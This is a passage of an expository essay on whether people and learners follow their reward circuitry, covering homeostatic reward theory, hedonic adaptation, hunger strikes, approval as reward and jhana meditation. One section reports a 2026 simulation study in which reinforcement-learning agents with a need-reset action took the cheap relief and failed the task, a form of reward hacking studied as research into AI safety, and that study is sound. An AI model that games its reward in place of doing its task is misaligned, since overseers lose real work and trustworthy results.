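Even so, people can learn through reward to want something other than reward. Suppose a woman learned as a girl, partly through praise, to care about being dependable. She now drinks, lets her children down, and wants to stop. She is offered two imaginary treatments, both free of side effects. The first removes her craving for alcohol. The second leaves the craving and the drinking but protects her liver and removes all her guilt and distress, as well as her family's. If she ultimately wants to feel good and have nobody angry with her, the second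 treatment should suit her better, because she can keep drinking. Many people would surely choose the first, because they want to be there when their children need them, and the second would only stop everyone from minding their absence.

If that guess is right, such a woman fails the signal standard. She may still meet the objects standard, because being dependable is the kind of thing that brought her praise when she was young. Her reward circuitry would then have produced both the craving and her wish to be rid of it. No one seems to have asked people in treatment which they would choose, though a questionnaire would be enough to start.

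## Satiety and hedonic adaptation

Most ordinary rewards lose their pull, sometimes within minutes, though some addictive drugs keep theirs after years of use. A thirsty walker may want a glass of water more than anything else, but after five glasses she would rather not have another. People also seem to get used to bigger things, such as a new house or a marriage, over months and years, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. In both cases, how strongly a person's reward circuitry responds to something depends on what she already has, so her wants have to keep changing to match that response.

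### Reward as the relief of a need

The body keeps quantities such as water, blood sugar and temperature close to a set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of reward on this fact. They define drive, D, as the distance between the body's present state and its set points, and reward as the amount by which an event reduces that distance:

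D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after

Here hᵢ is the current level of one quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and Σ adds up the shortfalls of all the quantities. n and m control how steeply drive rises as a need grows. To match animal behavior, n must be larger than m, and m larger than 1.

Suppose the walker is five glasses of water short and needs nothing else. If n is 4 and m is 2, her drive is the square of the number of glasses she lacks.

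| Glass | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Second | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Third | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sixth | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first glass is nine times as rewarding as the fifth, although both hold the same amount of water. The sixth is punishing because it takes her past the set point. The reward also depends on her other needs. If she is also five portions short of food, her drive starts at about 35.4 and the first glass lowers it to 29.7, a reward of only 5.7. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete in this way. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals, and a lack of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus.

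They also prove that if future rewards count for less than present ones, the behaviour that maximises reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time. Without discounting, the total reward on any route is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so the walker would have no reason to drink now rather than after nearly dying of thirst. With discounting, she does best to drink at once. She also can't gain by making herself thirsty. If salted peanuts put her five glasses short, she loses 25 in reward, and water that restores her one step later gives back only 0.9 × 25, or 22.5. But people who skip lunch to enjoy a large dinner seem to expect a gain from making themselves hungry, so the pleasure of a meal probably involves more than the relief of a need.

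For thirst, the theory avoids the circular reasoning that Collman objected to. Keramati and Gutkin complain that psychologists have often defined reward as whatever animals seek and then explained animals' behavior by saying that they seek reward. A researcher can measure how much water an animal's body lacks and work out the reward before seeing what the animal chooses. Nobody knows of a comparable set point for admiration or curiosity.

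### How taste can mislead the reward circuitry

The brain rewards drinking long before the body has absorbed the water. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for the other it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. Only the first group learned to use it. But when other animals got water by both routes at once, the total amount determined when they stopped.

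Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals use taste to estimate what a food or drink will do for the body, and that the reward depends on this estimate. The need for water, however, goes away only when water reaches the body. Keramati and Gutkin also suggest that animals seek saccharin because its taste leads them to expect energy that it does not contain. If so, Lenoir's rats, which preferred saccharin to cocaine, were making this mistake.

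To account for people eating rich food when they are already full, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, that doesn't depend on need. Suppose the table above described portions of cake, with a T of 4 for each. The sixth portion would then be worth 3, the seventh 1 and the eighth −1, so the eater would stop two portions too late. Their simulated agents also overate and settled above the set point. This describes overeating without really explaining it, since they chose T to produce the result. But it does show that a person who faithfully follows their reward circuitry can end up overweight even if the circuitry is only slightly off.

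### Whether satiety stops one reward from taking over

Water becomes less rewarding as a person drinks. If every reward worked this way, nobody could spend a lifetime on just one. A thirsty person would drink until she preferred food, eat until she preferred company, and so on. This pattern probably explains much of everyday life. It also removes one argument that humans are misaligned with their reward circuitry, because when a person turns down a sixth glass of water, her circuitry has already stopped favouring it.

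Satiety can't be the whole explanation. Some rats and mice that could stimulate their own brains showed no sign of satiety, so artificial stimulation seems to bypass whatever lets a full stomach reduce the reward of eating. The value of money is learned, and the body has no set point for it, so a rich man can want more of it indefinitely, even though each thing he buys eventually satisfies him. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* argues for a more general process, in which any repeated reward loses some of its power to reinforce, much as people stop noticing a ticking clock. This could apply to praise or music as well as food.

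Needs also return after they are met, so a reward that is strictly limited at any one moment can still occupy a learner forever if it becomes available again every few minutes.

### Simulated agents with a capped reward

Some AI researchers hope that limited rewards will be safer than unlimited ones, because cheating for a small reward shouldn't be worthwhile. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) tested this in simulations. An agent in a small grid of rooms had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it had three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need grew with every step, and the agent gained reward when its total drive from these needs fell and lost reward when it rose. The drive started at 0.75, so the agent could never gain more than 0.75 from its needs in one attempt.

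Some agents also had an action that instantly reset all three needs to zero. These agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the reset. In a second task, the figures were none of 20 and 20 of 20. Yet an agent that used the reset once or twice and then reached the goal could collect at least 1.46 in reward, almost twice the most that any agent could get without reaching it.

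Metoyer cautiously concludes that the agents never learned the task, rather than that they preferred relief to work. Their choices stayed close to random. When the needs grew slowly, the agents used the reset less often than chance would predict, on 6 to 10 per cent of steps instead of 14. That was enough to keep their needs low and collect over 90 per cent of the maximum. Metoyer suspects, but has not tested, that this steady relief drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset brought the success rate back to 20 of 20, while a penalty of 0.01 left it at 3 of 20.

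Some agents came closer to chasing one reward forever. When their needs grew quickly, many spent their time repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, even without a reset. At one rate of growth, 18 of 20 agents ended up doing this. At a faster rate, Metoyer calculated that agents with this habit were losing reward overall because their other two needs went unmet. No agent ended up with the habit in the second task, so it depends on the details of the task.

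The simulations used small worlds and a single learning algorithm, and Metoyer makes no claim about rewards that evolved. But the learners got stuck on a limited reward even though pursuing it wasn't worthwhile, which refutes one general argument, that such a reward can't take over a learner's behaviour because pursuing it isn't worthwhile. People have far more experience to draw on, and they are rarely given a free button that removes hunger, boredom and loneliness together. Easy substitutes for meeting a need may still reduce how much someone finds out about better ways to meet it.

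### Lottery winners, widows and men without work

The best-known evidence for hedonic adaptation is weak. In 1978 Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the non-winners. The paralysed group was less happy, though by less than most people would expect. Popular accounts often exaggerate this into the claim that neither winning a fortune nor becoming paralysed affects happiness in the long run. With only 22 winners and 22 non-winners, the average difference between them had to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed a substantial effect of winning. They also had no record of how happy anyone had been beforehand.

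Panel studies avoid the second problem by questioning the same people year after year. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used twenty rounds of a German panel to see whether people return to their usual level of satisfaction after a major event. The data were compatible with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, but showed little sign of adaptation to unemployment among men. Satisfaction also changed before many of the events. A couple who will divorce next year are probably unhappy already, so comparing their later satisfaction only with the year before the divorce would make divorce look less harmful than it is.

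Results compatible with complete adaptation do not prove it, and averages can obscure large differences between people. Some widows may be happier than before while others never recover. Richard Lucas, who worked on the German study, reported separately in 2007 that long-term disability was followed by a lasting fall in life satisfaction in German and British panels. Perhaps people adapt less to unemployment and disability than to marriage because a wedding happens once, while unemployment and disability keep producing new setbacks, such as another rejected application or another flight of stairs.

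Lotteries allow a better test of how wealth affects happiness, since luck decides which players win. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedish players in 2016, 5 to 22 years after the draws. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, these large winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and still were after ten years. Most had kept a good part of the money, and many worked fewer hours. They were much more satisfied with their finances but no more satisfied with their health, friends or family.

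The winners also rated themselves slightly happier, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lindqvist told the Swedish Institute for Social Research that people probably judge their happiness by how they feel at the moment, and their satisfaction by what they think they can demand of life. If so, the winners still considered their lives better a decade later, though their everyday mood may have changed very little. Someone who has grown used to comfort may also have raised her standard for an eight out of ten. Her answer would then stay the same even if she felt better than before.

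### Predicting how long a feeling will last

People often overestimate how long an event will affect their mood. In a 1998 study, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision about tenure, a permanent academic post. The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years, but those the university had previously refused were about as happy as those who had got tenure.

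Gilbert and Wilson offered two main explanations for why people overestimate how much an event will affect their happiness. People underestimate how well they will come to terms with a disappointment, for instance by deciding that they never much liked the department that rejected them. They also focus on the event and forget what else will occupy them. In a later experiment by Wilson's group, football fans who first described what else they would be doing after a match predicted that the result would affect their happiness less.

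Part of the error in people's predictions of their own happiness may come from how researchers ask. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that when people are asked to predict how happy they will be "in general", they tend to predict how they will feel about the event itself. When the prediction and the later report used the same question, people were considerably more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that many studies without this flaw also find the error. The error probably exists, but its size is less certain than popular books suggest.

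These forecasts don't measure learned value directly. An assistant professor may tell a researcher that tenure would make her happy for years, but work in the laboratory at weekends because she enjoys the work or fears her head of department. Still, if learned values were too high, we would expect forecasts to be consistently too high as well.

### Momentary happiness and prediction errors

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, studied adaptation on a scale of minutes. Twenty-six people made 150 choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble, and rated their current happiness after every two or three choices. On average, their money grew from £20 to £28.51, but their happiness did not increase. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Happiness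 still fluctuated during the task, typically changing by about 17 points from one rating to the next.

A formula with three ingredients accounted for about half of this movement:

happiness = w₀ + Σ fᵏ (w₁C + w₂E + w₃δ)

The sum runs over past choices, and k is how many choices ago each one took place. C is the money a person took for certain. If they gambled instead, E is what the gamble paid on average and δ is the prediction error, the actual payment minus E. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ were all positive. The forgetting factor f averaged 0.61, so a win five choices ago mattered about 8 per cent as much as a win just now (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08). The formula does not include a person's total winnings.

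The weight on the prediction error (w₃) was larger than the weight on the expected payment (w₂). So a promising gamble cheers people up while they wait but makes a given payment less enjoyable when it comes. Suppose w₂ is 1 and w₃ is 2. A person who expects £1 and gets £1 gains 1 point of happiness. If she had expected £2, she would have gained 2 points from the expectation and lost 2 from the prediction error, leaving her no happier.

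Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a version of the game for points on their phones. In FORRT's database of repeated studies, the entry *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* lists a preregistered replication from 2021 that mostly confirmed the original result. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* also found that prediction errors affect mood more than expected payments do, including in a clinical sample.

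Rutledge and colleagues connect their result with the "hedonic treadmill", the idea that people keep returning to their usual level of happiness however much they gain. The formula explains why a growing bank balance doesn't make people steadily happier, but it doesn't produce complete adaptation. Somebody who received a guaranteed £2 at every choice, instead of £1, would stay happier for as long as this continued, because C would stay higher. To adapt completely, she would have to start comparing the £2 with what she now usually gets. Rutledge and colleagues think this could happen if people kept updating their estimates, but their game did not test it. *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the ‘How’ and ‘Why’ of Wellbeing* (Rusk, 2022) describes a model in which prediction errors drive emotion more generally, and that model does reproduce adaptation to changed circumstances.

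A later experiment suggests that mood may follow learning more than gain. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people choose repeatedly between two racing cars. The screen showed the random number of points each car would earn if it won, but people had to work out from past races which car was more likely to win. Their choices reflected both the points and the odds, but their happiness depended on how surprising it was that their car had won or lost. Surprise at the number of points explained their happiness much less well.

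These healthy people, with no drug involved, departed mildly from the pleasure standard by choosing partly for points that did little for their mood. But points in a laboratory game are a poor substitute for a salary, and people might feel the size of a reward more clearly if they needed it for living expenses.

### What a learner gains from adaptation

*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) used simulations to investigate why people get used to good things if doing so makes them less happy. The simulated agents searched a grid for food and received a reward of 1 for every step they spent at it. Some agents learned from this reward alone. Others learned from the reward minus what they had come to expect from that action, minus a fixed aspiration level, or minus both. Subtracting expectations made almost no difference when the food always stayed in the same place. In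 another test, the food moved every 1,250 steps.

| What the agent learned from | Average food payment over a lifetime |
|---|---|
| The payment alone | 840 |
| The payment minus expectation | 1,483 |
| The payment minus aspiration level | 2,669 |
| The payment minus both | 2,846 |

A simpler world with four locations shows how this works. With γ at 0.99, an agent that learns from the reward alone eventually values the food's location at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100. A second agent, with an aspiration level of 0.95, gets only 0.05 for each step at the food, so its value for the location settles at 5. When the food moves, both agents get a prediction error of about −1 on the first step without it. That error is a fifth of the second agent's value for the location, so it soon leaves to search elsewhere. It is only a hundredth of the first agent's value, so that agent stays for a long time. An agent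 that also subtracts its expectations values the location at about 1 and gets an error of about −2, so it leaves soonest.

An aspiration level also helps an agent find food in the first place. Every location without food gives a slightly negative reward, which makes unvisited places look better by comparison. Dubey and colleagues treat the reward that remains after the subtractions as a crude measure of happiness. By that measure, the agents that gathered the most food were moderately unhappy, while agents with very low aspirations were content but found little food.

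Aspirations can also be too high. In a larger grid, reaching the food sent the agent back to a starting point it had visited many times and learned to rate very low. One agent learned to take a roundabout route to the food, apparently because this delayed its return. Subtracting expectations corrected this because the agent already expected the starting point to be bad, which made returning there less disappointing.

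None of these agents could plan, so they had to unlearn an old location by repeatedly getting less reward there than predicted. A person who hears that the bakery has moved can go straight to the new address. The benefit of adaptation may therefore be smaller for people than in the simulations, and greatest when they know little about how their circumstances have changed.

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker gave a different reason for hedonic adaptation in 2007. They assumed that feelings have a limited range and that people can't tell very similar feelings apart. Suppose a farmer's happiness can vary from 0 to 10, and she notices only differences of at least 1. If that range has to cover every harvest from nothing to 1,000 baskets, a field that yields 480 will feel the same to her as one that yields 520. If it covers only 450 to 550, the two fields are 4 points apart and she will plant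 the better one. But if she moves to richer land where fields yield around 800 baskets, they will all feel like a 10, and she won't be able to tell good fields from poor ones unless the range shifts upward.

On this account, natural selection would favour people whose happiness depends on what they are used to and on what their neighbours have, because a neighbour's harvest indicates what the land can yield. The argument shows only that adaptation would be useful if the assumptions hold. If it is right, adaptation is part of the reward circuitry itself, and a farmer who soon gets used to her 800 baskets is responding as she evolved to, even though she might wish she didn't.

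### Whether the treadmill is a mistake

Someone who works towards a promotion for years, enjoys it for a month and then longs for the next one seems to have learned nothing from experience. The prediction standard requires learned values to match the reward to come, and whether she fails it depends on what has faded.

Perhaps only the surprise fades. The dieter's sweets stayed equally rewarding while her prediction error shrank. If people mostly feel the error, she would have enjoyed the sweets less and less as her learned value became more accurate. A promotion could work the same way. The higher salary might stay as rewarding as ever, but the person promoted would notice this only if she lost it. In that case, her continued ambition is what learning from prediction errors should produce. She would do well by the prediction standard but badly by the pleasure standard, because she is pursuing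 something she no longer much enjoys.

Alternatively, the reward itself may shrink, as the reward from water does for the walker and the reward from food did for some of Dubey's agents. An accurate learner would then allow for the shrinkage. Suppose a promotion brings a reward of 10 in the first month, and the reward halves every month after that. With a monthly discount factor γ of 0.9, the promotion is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 18. A person who expects the reward to stay at 10 forever values the promotion at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 100, which is more than five times the correct value. Inexperience can explain this mistake before her first promotion, but the disappointing months afterwards should produce negative prediction errors and lower her estimate.

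Experience may not lower the value a person places on promotions fast enough. If each promotion corrects half of the remaining mistake, her value for the next one falls from 100 to 59, 39, 28 and 23. After four promotions it is still more than a quarter too high, and few careers include many more than that. Each new post also looks different from the last, so she may not apply the lesson. Wilson and Gilbert found that people also remember past feelings as stronger than they were. A person can therefore follow the learning rule exactly and still overvalue rare events for most of her life. Too few repetitions can't explain overvaluing a frequent event, such as a daily dessert, for more than a few weeks.

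Some people who seem to be on a hedonic treadmill may not be making a mistake. The Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied with their lives after ten years, though not measurably happier. If a woman wants a promotion so that she can work fewer hours or stop worrying about money, her mood returning to normal within months is little evidence that she was wrong to want it.

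## Asceticism, fasting and self-starvation

Asceticism is the practice of denying oneself ordinary pleasures for a religious or moral purpose. It looks like a clear case of people defying their reward circuitry, because hunger and sexual desire are innate drives and ascetics resist them for years. Keramati and Gutkin's theory implies that food becomes more rewarding the longer a person goes without it, so someone who has eaten nothing for a month should find food almost impossible to refuse. Yet some people have refused food until they died, and many more give up sex for life.

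### Celibacy and fasting in religious life

Nearly 600,000 Catholic nuns and sisters have promised lifelong celibacy. Theravada Buddhist monks follow 227 rules, including a ban on sex, punishable by expulsion, and a ban on solid food between noon and dawn. Greek Orthodox Christians who keep all their church's fasts eat no meat on about 180 to 200 days a year.

A vow of celibacy shows what someone intends, but people break vows. The psychotherapist Richard Sipe, a former monk, estimated in 1990 that only about half of American Catholic priests were celibate at any given time. He relied on some 1,500 interviews and case histories, including those of his own patients, so the true figure could be quite different. Some of the priests who abstained may also have had little interest in sex before they took their vows, but nobody measured this.

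Sallekhana, the Jain fast to death, is much more demanding. Jainism, an Indian religion, teaches that the effects of past deeds cling to the soul and that austerity helps remove them. A Jain who is very old or incurably ill may ask her family and a religious teacher for permission to give up solid food, then other nourishment, and finally water. By common estimates, around 200 people a year complete the fast, out of more than four million Jains in India. In August 2015 the High Court of Rajasthan ruled that the practice was a form of suicide and therefore a crime, but the Supreme Court suspended the ruling within weeks.

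Sallekhana provides limited evidence about hunger, because most people who undertake it are already near death, and dying people often lose their appetite. Healthy young people who starve themselves are harder to explain.

### The men who refused food in 1981

In March 1981, Irish republicans held in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland began a hunger strike to make the British government treat them as political prisoners. Over the next seven months, 23 men took part, joining one after another. Melaugh's *The Hunger Strike of 1981* lists how each man's strike ended.

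| How the strike ended | Men | Days without food |
|---|---|---|
| He died | 10 | 46 to 73 |
| His family intervened | 4 | 42 to 70 |
| He stopped because his family was going to intervene | 1 | 55 |
| He came off the strike because of a medical problem | 2 | About 12, and 32 |
| He stopped when the whole strike ended on 3 October | 6 | 13 to 55 |

Melaugh records no man who simply gave in to hunger. But these men were not typical. They had volunteered, their leaders had chosen them, and those who joined after May knew that giving up would mean letting down friends who had died.

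The first of them, Bobby Sands, kept a diary for seventeen days. The prison officers put larger meals than usual on a table in front of him. On the fifth day, he wrote in *The diary of Bobby Sands* that he could ignore this food but longed for brown bread, butter, Dutch cheese and honey. Two days later, after losing about three kilograms, he wrote that hunger pangs were not troubling him. This seems to be common. The Irish Times' *Starving to death* explains that hunger pangs disappear after the first week or so and that some strikers become euphoric.

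If that is right, simple drive theory is wrong about long fasts, because hunger fades while the body's shortage of food keeps growing. A man in his fifth week without food may struggle less against appetite than an ordinary dieter does. He still has to accept weakness, pain and the prospect of death, which his innate circuits presumably also treat as bad.

According to CAIN, an online archive about the Northern Ireland conflict, republican leaders outside the prison had asked Sands to keep the diary. He knew others would read it, so he had reason to play down his hunger. The diary is therefore better evidence of how he wanted to appear than of how hungry he felt. How he wanted to appear may matter just as much if his supporters' good opinion helped him keep going.

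### Approval as a rival reward

Hunger strikers and monks may still be obeying their reward circuitry, because something else rewards them more than food or sex would. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes describes one candidate, an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. A person receives a reward when someone she likes or admires feels good about her or what she is doing, and a punishment when that person feels bad about either. The strength of the effect depends on how friendly she feels towards the other person and how strongly her body reacts to the encounter. Friends and idols therefore matter most, and an enemy's disapproval may not hurt at all.

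Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Sands was just as selective about whose example and opinion mattered to him. He wrote that he had always looked up to James Connolly, whom the British had executed after the Easter Rising of 1916, and he listed earlier republicans who had died on hunger strike. He was happy when a note from his mother showed that her fighting spirit had returned. When a Catholic bishop condemned the strike, Sands was angry but unmoved. He also seems to have rather enjoyed the prison officers' bewilderment.

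In Byrnes's theory, thoughts can trigger Approval Reward, so it can operate when nobody is watching. Imagining an admired person's reaction gives a fainter version of the reward that the real reaction would give. Because this is quick and effortless, people get into the habit of doing it, perhaps 10,000 times a day, usually without noticing. We call the result pride. For example, when someone important to Byrnes praises an essay he has written, he feels a strong urge to reread it. He eventually realised that he was imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

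A monk alone in his cell could still care how he would look to his abbot, or to a saint who died centuries ago. Byrnes observes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that people can care how they would look to Jesus or even to a cartoon character. Being certain that no one will find out doesn't immediately remove the feeling. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which is frightening even for someone who knows that the spider can't get out.

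The theory also suggests why ascetics so often describe their struggle as one between themselves and their bodies. Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and laugh at bookworms, Byrnes expects her to regard the walk as what she really wants and the book as a bad habit. If her friends had the opposite opinions, so would she. Thinking about herself brings to mind how she looks to others, so the desires they admire feel like her own. A monk whose heroes were celibate would therefore experience his vow as his own will and his lust as foreign to him, even though both came from his reward circuitry.

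Some independent evidence suggests that pride works as a reward. In an article by Estrada for the University of California, Santa Barbara, the psychologist Daniel Sznycer calls pride "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts that others value. Sznycer and his colleagues asked people in many countries how proud various acts and traits would make them, and compared the answers with how highly other people valued the same things. The two matched closely, even in Japan, where, according to the article, some researchers had expected people not to promote themselves. But this work shows only that pride follows what other people value, not that it is strong enough to overcome starvation.

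The brain circuit is more speculative. Byrnes suspects that two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus register whether someone is a friend or an enemy, but as far as he knows, nobody has found them.

Another difficulty is that no one knows how rewarding approval is compared with food. Suppose a faster imagines being admired 10,000 times a day. If each moment is a thousandth as rewarding as a meal, she gets the equivalent of ten meals a day and should keep fasting. If each is only a hundred-thousandth as rewarding, she gets a tenth of a meal and should eat. Without a measurement, approval can explain both a fast to the death and one that ends within hours.

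If ascetics are motivated by approval, they do well by the objects standard, since praise is one of the things that rewarded them as children. One part of their reward circuitry would then have overridden another, so it would be misleading to say that they had defeated the circuitry itself.

### Beliefs that experience cannot correct

People also fast because of what they believe will follow. A belief about life after death may last a lifetime, whether or not it is true, because the believer can't check it the way she can go to a bakery and find it shut.

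Suppose a woman expects 60 days of fasting to lead to paradise. Each day of hunger costs her 5 units of reward, she values paradise at 1,000, and her daily discount factor is 0.99. If she plans using these beliefs, the fast is worth

V(start) = −5 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁵⁹) + 0.99⁶⁰ × 1,000 ≈ −226 + 547 = 321

If there is no paradise, the fast is worth −226, but nothing that happens during it reveals her mistake. She expected the hunger, so it produces no prediction error, and the absence of paradise can't produce one while she is alive. The value she assigns to the plan even rises as she goes on, reaching 985 with one day left. She fails the prediction standard as badly as anyone could, but more experience would not help her the way it would help someone who expects too much from a promotion.

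The calculation doesn't explain why a paradise that nobody has visited should appeal to her. Reading about cocaine doesn't make Byrnes want it, and one might expect a description of heaven to have just as little effect. Sands's diary suggests how people might come to want heaven. On the day he longed for bread and honey, he consoled himself with the thought of "a great feed up above", if he was worthy of it. Then he had the awful thought that perhaps nobody eats in heaven, and decided that whatever they had instead must be better. He was evidently using meals he had enjoyed to imagine heaven, so ordinary rewards may have made the idea appealing, even though no reward could then test it.

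The belief could also get its force from other people. Beren Millidge thinks most values come from language and culture, so he would not expect the belief to need much support from innate rewards. But he also thinks culture guides people mainly when no innate drive is pressing. That fits the later weeks of a hunger strike, when the pangs have faded, better than the first.

Belief in an afterlife can't be essential to self-starvation, because people without that belief have starved themselves too. Holger Meins, a member of the West German far-left Red Army Faction, died on hunger strike in 1974, and dozens of far-left prisoners in Turkey died the same way in the early 2000s. Presumably they believed that their deaths would help their cause, and, like people who die expecting an afterlife, they could not find out if they were wrong.

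Jain teaching complicates the view that people fast to death only for a promised reward. The *Tattvartha Sutra*, an ancient text that most Jains accept, lists five faults that spoil sallekhana, the Jain fast to death. They include wishing to live, wishing to die, dwelling on past pleasures and hoping for enjoyment in a future life. A woman who fasts to reach heaven is therefore doing it wrongly by the standards of her own religion. She may still hope for heaven, and the need for such a rule suggests that many people did.

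### Training oneself out of craving

The Jain list suggests that another possible aim of asceticism is to stop wanting things. This aim is central to Buddhism, which traces suffering to craving and holds that a person can train until the craving ends. On this account, a monk avoids sex and evening meals partly because giving in to a craving sustains it, and he hopes that after enough years he will have few cravings left to resist.

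This would be a real change in the person's motivation, unlike one reward outweighing another. If training has weakened a monk's desires, staying celibate should be much easier in his thirtieth year than in his third, and his brain and body should react less to sexual images than a novice's do, even after allowing for age. Celibacy should stay about as hard if he is holding his desires down with pride or willpower. Sipe's estimate suggests that the desire persists in many priests, although Catholic training does not mainly aim to remove it.

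The theory still has to explain why anyone would start. A novice wants to be free of craving before the practice has changed his values. He might say that craving hurts or that his teacher seems enviably calm, and some reasons like these are easy to connect with innate rewards. So reward could have led him to a practice that later changed what he finds rewarding.

Buddhist writers also claim that giving up ordinary pleasures makes a better kind possible. *Jhana meditation* quotes a passage of scripture in which the first of the states called jhana brings a happiness "born of seclusion" from sensual pleasures. There are traditionally eight of these states, which meditators reach by concentrating for a long time on a single object, often the breath. The early ones are supposed to be blissful and the later ones calm and nearly empty of content. If the accounts are accurate, practitioners can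 produce intense pleasure whenever they like, without drugs or electrodes.

### Bliss on demand

In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (2013), Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues scanned the brain of a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of practice. He compared the first jhana to continuous multiple orgasms, but it made his head move too much for the scanner, so they began with the second. He compared the second to opening a birthday present and finding exactly what he had most wished for. Activity in his nucleus accumbens rose steeply as he entered the second jhana.

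Hagerty and colleagues considered whether he might be triggering the reward indirectly. Brain areas involved in movement became less active, so he was probably not rocking himself into a trance. Areas for sight and hearing also became less active, which makes it less likely that he was replaying happy memories. The researchers concluded that he was stimulating his own reward system by thought alone.

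However, activity in his nucleus accumbens rose only moderately in the second jhana. It fell almost to its resting level in the third, although practitioners describe that state as just as joyful, and below its resting level in the fifth. Hagerty and colleagues suggest that a modest reward signal feels enormous when most of the brain is quiet. That is possible, but it is hard to rule out other explanations with a single subject who always went through the states in the same order. Activity in the nucleus accumbens also cannot be used to tell pleasure from wanting.

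Matthew Sacchet's group at Harvard Medical School has since studied a larger sample. In *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025), they scanned 20 meditators, who averaged about 20,500 hours of practice, during jhana and, for comparison, while counting down from 10,000 in fives or recalling the past week. They measured how closely each small patch of brain tissue fluctuated in step with its neighbours, which they treat as an index of activity. During jhana this measure fell in the prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and rose in areas at the back that process sight and bodily sensation.

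It also fell in the substantia nigra, which contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. This drop would be surprising if jhana stimulated the dopamine system the way an electrode does, although the measure doesn't directly record neurons firing. The orbitofrontal result is puzzling too, because Hagerty's meditator had shown more activity in part of that region. *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* (2024), an earlier study of one person by Sacchet's group, had linked the region to the pleasure of jhana. The studies used different measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they don't establish that jhana produces a strong reward signal.

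*Nick Cammarata on Jhana*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Cammarata, an AI researcher, who rated jhana as 10 to 100 times better than casual sex. Yet he didn't do it much and usually forgot that he could. He said that having so much pleasure available had stopped him craving it. The blog's *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas* quotes a reader who likewise reported that the pleasure becomes no big deal with practice. Hagerty and colleagues note that meditators need less effort to reach the states over time, whereas drug users often need larger doses, and that nobody has reported withdrawal symptoms.

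A man interviewed for *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release* (2024) said that jhana was so pleasurable that of course you don't want to come out of it. The evidence that people don't overuse jhana comes mainly from enthusiasts with jobs and friends, and no one has followed a group of beginners to see how many neglect other things. Overuse could go unnoticed in monasteries, where a monk who spends ten hours a day in blissful absorption is likely to be admired for a habit that would make it impossible to keep an ordinary job. Buddhist teachers also have doubts about bliss. Buddhistdoor criticizes the pursuit of bliss on demand as a distraction from the purpose of the practice, and Ecstatic Integration's *Tuesday brunch* retells the story that the Buddha learned the jhanas from earlier teachers and found them good but not lasting.

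Sceptics ask why, if meditation can bring such pleasure, people don't do it all the time. Chapin can enter the jhanas, but accepts in *Pure Pleasure Isn't What You Want, or, Notes on the Jhānas* that the question is reasonable. Part of the answer may be that meditating takes effort. Astral Codex Ten asks readers to imagine a town with unlimited free food, sex, music and good company, and to say how many minutes away it would have to be before they went less than once a week. Most people would probably give a very small number.

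These meditators are the closest we have to people who have tried a safe pleasure device and can use it for the rest of their lives. Most of those who write about jhana don't spend their lives in it, and inexperience can't be the reason. If jhana produces a strong reward signal, they are evidence against the signal standard. But Hagerty and colleagues saw only a moderate rise in activity, and jhana could be very pleasant while producing little of the signal that reinforces behaviour. The learning rule would then predict what Cammarata describes, because sitting down to meditate would gain little value and he would tend to forget about it. In that case he has neglected something he greatly enjoys, and he fails the pleasure standard rather than the signal standard. Jhana may be an example of liking that exceeds wanting, which is the reverse of addiction.

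### Anorexia nervosa

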